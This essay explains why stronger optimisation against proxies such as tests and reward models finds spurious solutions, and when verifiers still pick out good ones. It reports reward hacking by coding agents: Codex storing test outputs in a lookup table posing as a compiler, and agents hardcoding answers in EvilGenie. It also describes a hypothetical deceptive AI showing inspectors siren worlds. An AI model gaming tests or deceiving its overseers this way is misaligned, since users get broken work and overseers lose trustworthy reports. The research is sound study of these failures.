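# Why more powerful optimizers find more spurious solutions, and whether a verifier can pick out the good ones

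## Searching, scoring and checking

Optimisation means searching through possibilities for the one that scores highest on some measure. The measure is usually a stand-in for something that is hard to observe directly. Schools use exam marks as a stand-in for learning, and software teams use automatic tests as a stand-in for working code. A search that selects on the stand-in may return a spurious solution, which scores well but lacks the quality the score is meant to indicate. AI safety researchers are particularly worried about this because AI systems can search much harder than people can, and many of these researchers think that a harder search returns more spurious results. Researchers also study how well a test, a judge or a proof checker can pick out the good solutions when most of the candidates are bad.

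### A program and ten tests

Suppose someone needs a program that determines whether a given year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. They have no time to read code, so they write ten tests instead. The tests cover ten different years between 1996 and 2024, six of them leap years, and give the right answer for each. A search then goes through programs and returns one that passes all ten.

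It might return a program with the full rule, or one that leaves out the exception for centuries and answers yes to every year divisible by 4. It might also return a program with no rule, which stores the ten years with their answers and answers no to every other year. All three pass. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so we could compare the programs with the truth on every year from 1801 to 2200. The full rule gets all 400 right. The program without the century exception gets 397, missing 1900, 2100 and 2200. The program with the stored answers gets 309, only because most years are not leap years, and it will be wrong about 2028.

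Each program here is a *candidate*, and the *solution space* is the set of all candidates the search could return. The *generator* is whatever produces them, whether a person, a language model or a random process. Any generator produces some candidates often and others almost never. The *base distribution* is how often each candidate is produced before any selection.

The solution space and the base distribution can give very different impressions of the same problem. If we distinguish programs only by their answers over the 400-year cycle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible behaviours. Of these, 2³⁹⁰ (a number with 118 digits) agree with all ten tests, and exactly one is right. The customer's chances are better than these counts suggest, because a competent programmer does not pick among behaviours at random. She writes the full rule most of the time, occasionally forgets the centuries, and practically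 never produces any other behaviour.

A candidate's *true value* is how good it is by the standard that matters, which here is whether it is right for every year. The *proxy* is the measurable score that the search uses instead, which here is the number of tests a program passes. The leap-year case is unusually easy because 400 comparisons are enough to determine the true value. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes the same distinction for AI systems that carry out research, but treats true quality as something nobody can compute in practice. Akhbari also divides the complaint that such systems lack "taste" into separate faults that need different repairs. A system may rarely propose good candidates, or it may propose them and then score them wrongly.

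A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. The ten tests are one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, also counts majority votes among a model's answers, language models acting as judges, and reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the *true-accept rate* is the share of good candidates it accepts, and the *false-accept rate* is the share of bad candidates it accepts. Suppose students hand in 1,000 leap-year programs, 600 right and 400 wrong. The tests accept 594 of the right ones, because six exceed a time limit, and 40 of the wrong ones, most of which omit the rule for century years. The true-accept rate is then 99% and the false-accept rate 10%. The share of accepted programs that are right depends on both rates and on the share of submitted programs that were right.

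The false-accept rate depends on the generator as well as the tests. Suppose a generator writes programs whose answer for each year is set by a coin toss. Each program passes ten yes-or-no tests with probability 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the false-accept rate is about 0.1%. If the generator instead reads the test file and writes programs that store the answers, the same ten tests have a false-accept rate of 100%.

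Programs of this last kind turn up in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible set of tests to work against and a hidden set that combined the same features in realistic ways. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table for its own "compiler" to look up. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by the visible tests, so it selected the table. Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. Far more of the failures resembled the program that leaves out the centuries, with features that worked alone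 but broke in combination.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) draws a similar line between hardcoded answers and "heuristic" solutions, which have some structure and pass many or all of the tests but fail in general, for instance by always returning 0 for large inputs. On 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running a 2025 model, hardcoded answers in 2.1% of cases and submitted heuristics in 20.7%. Codex did each in 0.7%. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed both the visible tests and a second, held-out set. Nine further problems had faulty tests, most often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. A genuine solution was unlikely to pass these tests, and Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems and Claude Code on three. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the fact that when a verifier rejects good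 candidates, a larger share of the ones it accepts are spurious.

### Goodhart's law and a sharper claim

The general observation behind these cases comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, held that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", but this wording came later and is less exact about what goes wrong. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, not regularities that were accidents all along. Among programs that students write in good faith, passing the ten tests correlates with being correct. That correlation depends on the good faith, and it disappears once a generator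 starts writing programs to pass the tests.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection in much the same way as the leap-year search, letting through only states whose proxy score reaches a threshold. It distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. In the extremal kind, very high scores come from a region where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, someone raises the score in a way that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who alters the marks. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that these mechanisms tend to appear in sequence as optimisation gets stronger, starting with noise and ending with adversaries. If this is right, a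 proxy that holds up under weak optimisation has been tested only against the mechanisms that appear first.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a sharper claim than Goodhart's, which he named Goodhart's Curse. He argued that an optimizer pushing hard for a high proxy score will seek out places where the proxy overestimates the true value, even if no part of the system has ill intent. Ten tests can misjudge a program either way, since a time limit can fail a correct program and a gap in the tests can let a bad one through. The search discards programs that the tests underrate and keeps those that they overrate, so errors that cancel out over all candidates may not cancel out among the winners. (Decision analysts call the version with purely random error the optimizer's curse.) Yudkowsky expected the problem to grow with the optimizer's power, because a more powerful optimizer in effect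 searches a larger space and has more errors to find, including small ones that a weaker search would have missed.

He also admitted that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and he passed on an example in which it does little harm. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the candidate with the highest U will usually have a V below its U, yet choosing it is the best way to get a high V. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A proxy that overrates every candidate by the same constant still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on it does no damage however long the search goes on. Some later work proves the claim in particular settings. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless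 the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify.

### Measuring pressure in bits

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search selects for the proxy, and it has a convenient unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the outcome that a search achieved and asks how likely a random draw would be to do at least as well. The answer in bits is

log₂ (1 / probability that a random draw does at least as well).

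*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. The best of 1,024 random candidates is roughly a one-in-1,024 outcome, worth ten bits, and in general the best of 2ⁿ candidates is worth n bits. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates needed, so 20 bits take about a million candidates and 30 bits about a billion. For the coin-tossing generator, passing all ten tests is also worth ten bits. A search through 1,024 of its programs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and that program will almost certainly be wrong about many other years.

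Machine-learning papers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of returned candidates from the base distribution. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) considers a search that draws candidates until one lands in some acceptable set. The two measures agree exactly for this search, because the divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's probability, so a one-in-1,024 set again gives ten bits. The other common procedure, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Its divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats (units based on the natural logarithm), which for N = 1,024 is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. For any N, this bound is within about a bit and a half of log₂ N, which is ten bits in this example.

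One weakness of the bit count is that it uses only the ranking of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that coming second out of three should count for more when second place is almost as good as first than when it barely beats last. The count also depends on the choice of base distribution, and one reader of that essay replied that finding the right one is practically the whole problem. For a program generator the choice is at least concrete, since one can run the generator without selection and look at its output. A more basic limit is that the bits measure selection on the proxy, so ten bits of selection on the tests may have produced either a correct program or a table of ten answers.

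### Three ways to strengthen a search

The easiest way to make a search more powerful is to draw more candidates from the same generator. The base distribution doesn't change, so the search can only return candidates the generator could have produced on its first try, but rare candidates become more likely to appear. If a model writes a program with stored answers once in 10,000 attempts, a search over 100 programs has a 1% chance of finding one, and a search over 100,000 is almost certain to find one.

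A more capable generator changes the base distribution. A better model writes the full leap-year rule more often, but it may also be better at finding the test file or at writing wrong programs that pass all ten tests. The bit count doesn't capture this change, because it only measures selection from a given base distribution. A strong model may write on its first try a program that a weak model reaches only with ten bits of selection.

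Training against the verifier goes further than repeated drawing because the scores of past candidates shape future ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights towards whatever scored well, so a trick that was once a rare accident can become common and carry over to new tasks. Training can also apply more pressure than is practical with repeated drawing. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to get that far. However, OpenAI warned that a nat from one method is not equivalent to a nat from the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran both methods against a proxy reward model, while a second, fixed model stood in for the true value.

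This kind of feedback does not require changing the weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an optimiser revised a language model's written instructions and another model judged the system's explanations. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Many searches combine the methods. The search that selected the C lookup table builds new programs by revising the highest-scoring program so far, so scores influence later candidates within a run even though nobody trains the model.

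Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that at least one candidate is good, known as *coverage*, times the probability that the verifier picks a good one when there is one. These two probabilities can differ greatly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, repeated samples from a small Llama model included a right answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote over the samples got only about 43% right. When does optimizing a proxy harder yield more spurious solutions rather than better ones? And what does a verifier need in order to find a good candidate when bad ones vastly outnumber good ones?

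## Why the highest-scoring candidate tends to be overrated

Random errors are enough to produce the optimizer's curse, even if the proxy has no systematic flaw. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of several investments, and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that investment turns out to be worth less than its estimate, even if the analysts don't tend to guess high.

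To see why, write

score = true value + error

and suppose that the error averages zero over all candidates. A candidate can come top because its true value is high or because its error is high, and usually it is a bit of both. The winners therefore have positive errors on average. In the simplest case, three candidates have identical true values, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The search can then select only on error, and the winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such candidates the excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

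The excess is smaller when the candidates' true values are further apart, because true value then has more influence on which candidate scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three candidates in a correction to their paper. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the highest-scoring candidate is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

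### Normal errors

Now suppose that true values vary too. Let true values and errors be independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because true value and error have the same spread, they contribute equally on average to any given score. About 2.3 of the winner's 4.6 is therefore real. In general the real share of a score is

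variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The overestimate grows as the search gets longer, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but the true value of the top-scoring candidate grows just as fast. Someone who trusts the scores will be more disappointed after a longer search, but will still have been right to search longer. Picking the top-scoring candidate is also the best use of the scores, because a candidate's expected true value rises steadily with its score.

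If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 scores is about 7.2, of which only 1.4 is real. The extra noise raises the winning score but makes the winning candidate worse, so one can't compare two proxies by their winners' scores.

### A rare, large error

This example keeps the same true values, but the error is 0 for almost every candidate and +100 for one in 10,000, regardless of true value. The variance of this error is 100² / 10,000 = 1, the same as in the first normal example, so the correlation between score and true value is also the same, about 0.71. Yet someone who checked 300 random candidates would have a 97% chance of finding no errors.

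A search over 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of containing no flawed candidate, in which case it returns the one with the highest true value. The winner's true value averages 2.9, compared with 2.3 under normal errors. A search over 30,000 candidates does much worse because it contains three flawed candidates on average, and any one of them outscores every sound candidate. The winner's true value falls to about 0.9, so a person who could judge true value directly would do better by picking the best of four.

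If the search goes on to a million candidates, the winner's true value recovers to about 2.5. By then around 100 candidates are flawed, all with the same error, so the flawed candidate with the highest true value wins. This recovery depends on the errors being equal. If they varied in size and the largest usually beat the next largest by a wide margin, the search would return the candidate with the largest error, and its true value would be no better than a random candidate's.

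### Errors that are larger for bad candidates

In both examples the error is independent of true value, so picking by score is at least as good on average as picking at random. Picking by score can be worse than random when the error depends on true value.

Yudkowsky gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have normal errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased. But on average, the highest estimate is about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours the actions whose values are estimated least accurately, and there is roughly a 90% chance that a bad action comes top. The winner is worth about −$17 on average, whereas a random pick is worth −$5.

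Adding more actions of both kinds makes this worse, because it gives the noisy estimates more chances to produce a huge error. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a similar case, in which some regions of the solution space have noisier scores than others. In that simulation, the average true value of the highest-scoring solution falls as the search gets stronger, and eventually drops below the average from random sampling.

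Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for true values before anyone sees the scores. Under normal assumptions, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + real share × (score − prior mean).

When all errors have the same spread, this remedy shrinks every score toward the mean by the same proportion, so the expectations change but the ranking doesn't. When the spreads differ, the ranking can change too. The ten actions have a mean value of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. With that prior, an estimate of $96 from the noisy group shrinks to about −$3, because the remedy keeps only 2% of its distance from the mean. An estimate of $12 from the precise group hardly changes, so the remedy picks a good action.

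A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* tried something similar with boxes of coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest read 60. The adjustment can therefore pick out a better box, but only if one knows which labels the dice altered and by how much.

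A reasoner may not know how the errors are distributed. Someone who faces the rare +100 error but believes the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 will adjust a score of 101 to 50.5 and still rank it first. Someone with the correct prior will subtract 100 and get 1. Abram Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, where selection picks up noise, but he withdrew this claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argued that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true, and that the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses a reasoner can write down.

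Demski thinks *calibration* is a better target. A forecaster is calibrated if its estimates can't be systematically corrected, so candidates it values at 5 are worth 5 on average. But calibration requires experience, and a strong search returns candidates with scores nobody has seen before. He also doesn't think averaging over many possible proxies solves the problem, because an average of slightly wrong proxies is itself a slightly wrong proxy. The average might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

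### Light and heavy tails

The normal error and the rare +100 error have the same variance but different *tails*, meaning that large errors become rare at different rates. The normal distribution has a light tail. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 4 is about 43 times rarer than an error above 3, and the factor is even larger for the step from 4 to 5. A power law has a heavy tail, where doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor.

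The most likely way to reach a very high score depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error. Suppose that true value and error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they add up to a score of 6. A true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6. High scores therefore tend to come from candidates with both a fairly high true value and a fairly large error. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are light-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true value.

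In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate, for several distributions, how well score and true value correlate among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks. In all but one of their results, they assume that errors are independent of true value.

When true values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the selected candidates falls to zero extremely slowly, and the average true value keeps rising. With exponential errors, and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches exactly zero once selection is strict enough. After that, further search doesn't change the average true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law. Under the *strong* version, which they find for power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative. The average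 true value rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection.

The negative correlation is surprising because the error is independent of the true value. It arises because, under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass a threshold, the further it overshoots on average if it passes. Suppose the error's probability density falls with the fifth power of its size. Errors that exceed some large value x then exceed it by x/3 on average. If the threshold is a score of 10, a candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if it passes, it scores 10 + 3 = 13 on average. A candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 and averages about 13.3 if it passes, so among candidates that pass, the worse ones score higher on average.

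An ordinary correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stricter selection. By their formula for that case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until only about one candidate in 50 billion is selected.

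The effect of selecting harder depends on whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. If some candidates are so good that true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy and true value rises towards 1, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If the error has the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only at about 22 bits of selection, or one candidate in four million, so a test at ten bits would miss it.

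Their most alarming result is the only one that doesn't assume independence. They construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of true value, but a heavier tail for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. This is an extreme version of Yudkowsky's ten actions, except that the mean and variance of the error would not distinguish the bad candidates from the good.

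*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI. It describes a benign regime, where true value has a heavier tail than the error, followed by weak and strong regimes as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. Developers can't tell which regime applies without knowing the error's tail, which would require a formal statement of the true goal. Nobody has one for something like human preferences. The paper concludes that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and that the strong regime is a plausible default.

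The first conclusion seems stronger than the second. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their case for the strong regime is that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unmeasured, and the error can grow along any of them. This is a reason to worry about heavy tails, but they haven't measured one. When people can check the answers, however, they can look at the tail directly.

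### Right and wrong answers as separate distributions

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies best-of-N on questions that have a right answer, where a reward model scores a language model's attempts. It treats right and wrong answers as two competing groups, each with its own distribution of scores. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

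Suppose both distributions are normal. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean. When n is small, the group with the higher mean has the advantage. As n grows, the spread counts for more and more, because √(2 ln n) multiplies it. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong answers eventually catch up. This happens when

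mean of right + spread of right × √(2 ln n) = mean of wrong + spread of wrong × √(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the turnover scale

n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, n* is about 260 samples. With a spread gap of 0.15, it is about 4.5 billion. Halving the spread gap quadruples the exponent, so a small improvement in a reward model can move the problem from searches of ordinary size to searches too large to be practical. A small error in measuring the spread gap can throw off the estimate of n* by just as much.

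In simulations by Yano and colleagues, n* agreed well with the best number of samples. But they describe it as the scale at which the wrong answers catch up, rather than the exact optimum, and the two can be far apart. Suppose that half of all answers are right and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. For a spread gap of 0.3, a direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 71% between 10 and 20 samples and falls to about 64% by n*, which is 260. For a spread gap of 0.15, the peak is near 1,200 samples, while n* is 4.5 billion. So n* shows whether the problem arises after few samples or many, but it is much too high to use as a limit on how long to search.

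Accuracy follows other patterns when the mean and spread are combined differently. If right answers' scores have both a higher mean and a wider spread than wrong answers' scores, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as more samples are drawn. If they have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy falls and then recovers. If they have a lower mean and a narrower spread, every extra sample lowers accuracy.

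Even in the favourable case, drawing more samples reduces the chance of failure slowly if the scorer is imperfect. With a perfect scorer, that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, because the search needs only one right answer. When the scores of right and wrong answers follow overlapping normal distributions, it shrinks only about as fast as an inverse power of the number of samples.

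Yano and colleagues also used several reward models to score real answers, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, a combination that leads to a downturn in accuracy. Best-of-N accuracy often levelled off or fell while coverage kept rising.

### Predicting the downturn

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N without assuming that scores are normally distributed. It ranks the candidates for each question by score and plots the average true value at each rank. The accuracy of best-of-N is a weighted average of this *calibration curve*, and the weight shifts towards the highest scores as N grows. At N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. More samples can therefore reduce accuracy only if the curve turns down somewhere,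 and a downturn among the very top scores affects only large searches.

When errors are independent and true values lie within a fixed range, the classification is much the same as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. With normal errors, the selected candidate's true value improves steadily as the search gets stronger. With exponential-tailed errors, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected candidate eventually becomes no better on average than one chosen at random. Even normal errors can make the result worse than random selection if they are larger for bad candidates.

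The curve also shows that a flaw affecting the top one in 10,000 scores is practically invisible until N approaches 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that testing a finite pool of candidates cannot rule out a downturn in a larger one. The +100 error is a simple example, since a pool of 100 candidates has a 99% chance of containing no error. This supports Maier and colleagues' claim that the breaking point is hard to locate in advance, but only for searches larger than any yet tested.

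Within the tested range, accuracy rarely fell as more answers were sampled. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers per question. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved a Python programming benchmark. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the second sample onwards and was down 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32. The data come from a 2024 benchmark, so the reward models are not recent.

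This seems to conflict with the wider spreads that Yano and colleagues often found among wrong answers. The size of the searches may partly explain the difference, because you see much less of the tail in 32 answers than in 10,000. The two groups also used different reward models and tasks.

Gui and colleagues used the top of the calibration curve in half of the data to predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on N, then tested the predictions on the other half. The predictions scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers scored 0.97 as a predictor, and there was not enough data to tell which of the two was better. The spread of the scores alone, without any labels for right and wrong, was useless as a predictor.

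### Measured downturns

In the best-known early measurement of a downturn, from 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to score solutions to mathematical word problems and had a language model write many solutions to each problem. The accuracy of the highest-scoring solution rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find solutions that fooled the verifier. Models have changed a great deal since then, but a curve of this shape is what we would expect if the verifier's scores varied more among wrong answers than among right ones.

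*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in simulated robots. At each step, a robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced known errors into the simulator, either adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the positions of objects or making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 test cases ten times each.

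Safe completion sometimes fell sharply as the number of candidates grew. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, with an over-responsive arm, the robot completed 82% of runs safely when it chose among 30 candidates but only 70% when it chose among 75. The share of runs with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. In a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, safe completion fell from 34% with 30 candidates to 14% with 50, then partly recovered with 75. In a soda-handover task, the rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

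Khattar and colleagues say they chose these cases because they showed larger effects. The soda result also rests on only ten runs at each setting. Over all 60 cases and all three kinds of damage, safe completion rose from 43.8% with a single candidate to 47.0% with 75, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an undamaged simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. On average, then, the errors removed about half of the gain in completions and most of the gain in safety, but using 75 candidates was still better than using one.

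Individual decisions provide better evidence for the mechanism. Khattar and colleagues counted how often the robot chose an action that the damaged simulator predicted to be safe but that violated a constraint in the accurate one. In one comparison, they used the same saved situations and candidates, varied only how many of the candidates the robot could choose from, and had it ignore any action that looked unsafe. With noisy object positions, these mistakes rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger search found more actions that only looked safe, and no filter that relied on the damaged simulator's predictions could have removed them.

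### Random sampling and gradient descent

All of this concerns searches that draw candidates independently and keep the best. Many searches instead start from one candidate and improve it in small steps. In gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, each step follows the slope of the score in the direction that improves it fastest. (When the aim is a higher score, the steps go uphill.)

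Scott Garrabrant asked whether local search makes Goodhart's law worse than random sampling does. He was thinking of human approval as a final check on AI-written designs, such as plans for a rocket. He suggested that people might judge well even among a great many random designs, but badly when a local search has adjusted a design step by step to win their approval. He proposed comparing candidates from each method that have the same proxy score, to see which have the higher true value.

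Two researchers replied with an experiment on small neural networks. They trained one network on random data and treated its output as the true value. They then trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate the first from only 50 examples. They sampled a million random points, optimized each with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared the optimized points with random points that had the same proxy score. Over ten repetitions, the optimized points consistently had lower true values than the random ones.

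The result reversed when the proxy was trained to match the true network's slope at the 50 examples instead of its output. Points found by gradient descent then had higher true values than random points with the same score. This makes sense because gradient descent uses only the slope, and a proxy can be nearly right about values but quite wrong about which direction is uphill. The experiment shows that the search method can raise or lower the true value of points with a given score. But the networks had only ten neurons per layer, so it is weak evidence of how much the method matters in a large system.

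The researchers also took the best of 100 random points by proxy score. As expected, these were no different from other random points with the same score. Best-of-N increases the chance of reaching a high score, but doesn't change what a candidate with that score is typically like. Gradient descent can change this, so candidates with the same proxy score may be better or worse depending on the kind of search that found them.

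Other commenters replied to Garrabrant that the shape of the error matters. If the error has many narrow peaks with wide bases, gradient descent will often climb one that random sampling would rarely hit. One commenter expected the opposite for rockets, at least when the proxy is human approval. Working rockets probably have many almost-working neighbours that lead up to them. A design that manipulates its judge may be isolated, so small steps are unlikely to reach it.

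John Maxwell argued that if a proxy is the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, it is best to maximise it as hard as possible, because the very highest scores will tend to have both high noise and high true value. Another reply stated more formally that, without any useful knowledge about the error, the candidate with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected true value. That candidate is still overrated, as in the example with normal errors. Maxwell added that the assumption of constant noise is important, because a learned proxy is likely to have larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, and the top scores might come mainly from those inputs.

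Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that if all one knows is that the proxy differs from the goal, and every possible difference is as likely as its exact opposite, then maximising the proxy is still the best policy because the possibilities cancel out. People who worry about Goodhart's law usually know more than this. For example, a factory that maximises straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails will end up with a lot of metal and few nails. Nobody expects the opposite error, which would mean that the owner wants metal even more than the proxy suggests.

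Armstrong shows that just knowing maximising the proxy would turn out badly is enough to stop an agent from maximising it blindly. One commenter doubted that this helps much, because unless the agent also knows something about the structure of the error, it can switch to another policy that scores almost as high and is just as bad.

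## How the size of the solution space changes the odds

A larger solution space contains more good candidates and more spurious ones. Stuart Armstrong argued that a search through a large enough space ends up selecting the spurious ones, using a thought experiment about choosing a future for humanity. In it, a superintelligent AI secretly wants to do harm, but its makers only let it design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, the plan is carried out exactly as described. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

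Armstrong thinks it would show the inspectors a *siren world*, which looks irresistibly attractive to them and conceals terrible suffering. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of questions people could ask about it, so suffering could exist in many places where nobody will look. He imagines a world that seems to teach its inspector what a good life is and resolves each doubt as it comes up.

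The evil AI is only there to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds for the one that inspectors like best could find a siren world that nobody designed. The search returns the highest-rated world, however rare it is. This answers an objection Armstrong considers, that good worlds are probably more common because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it. He expects the highest-rated world to be a *marketing world*, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. A marketing world need not hide anything evil, but it may still be a poor place to live, because people in a good world would not spend their time demonstrating their happiness to a hypothetical observer.

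In a comment, Armstrong imagined two superintelligences competing for the higher score on a scale they both know. One looks after independent people who are happy, and the other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. He thought the puppets would score higher. He also thought more checks wouldn't solve the problem, because if worlds must pass an automatic filter before people inspect them, the search will find worlds that are good at both passing the filter and impressing people.

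He proposed searching fewer worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren or marketing world, but it is also unlikely to be any good, and he guessed that finding a good one would take at least a trillion random worlds. He also suggested considering only the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already think are important, such as which of 25 different AIs to switch on. This gives 2²⁵ worlds, or about 34 million. A set that small probably doesn't include a marketing world, as long as none of the AIs is trying to impress the inspectors, and it is much more likely to include a good world than 34 million random ones would be.

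### How large a search should be

Suppose that a share p of candidates are good, and that a share q are spurious and score higher than every good one. All other candidates score lower than both. A search that draws N candidates will find pN good ones and qN spurious ones on average. When p and q are small,

chance of at least one good candidate ≈ 1 − exp(−pN)

chance of no spurious candidate ≈ exp(−qN).

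The search returns a good candidate only if it draws at least one good candidate and no spurious ones. N should therefore be well above 1/p and well below 1/q. The chance of success is roughly the product of the probabilities of these two events, which is highest when N = ln(1 + p/q) / p.

| Good candidates per spurious one (p/q) | Best search size | Chance of returning a good candidate |
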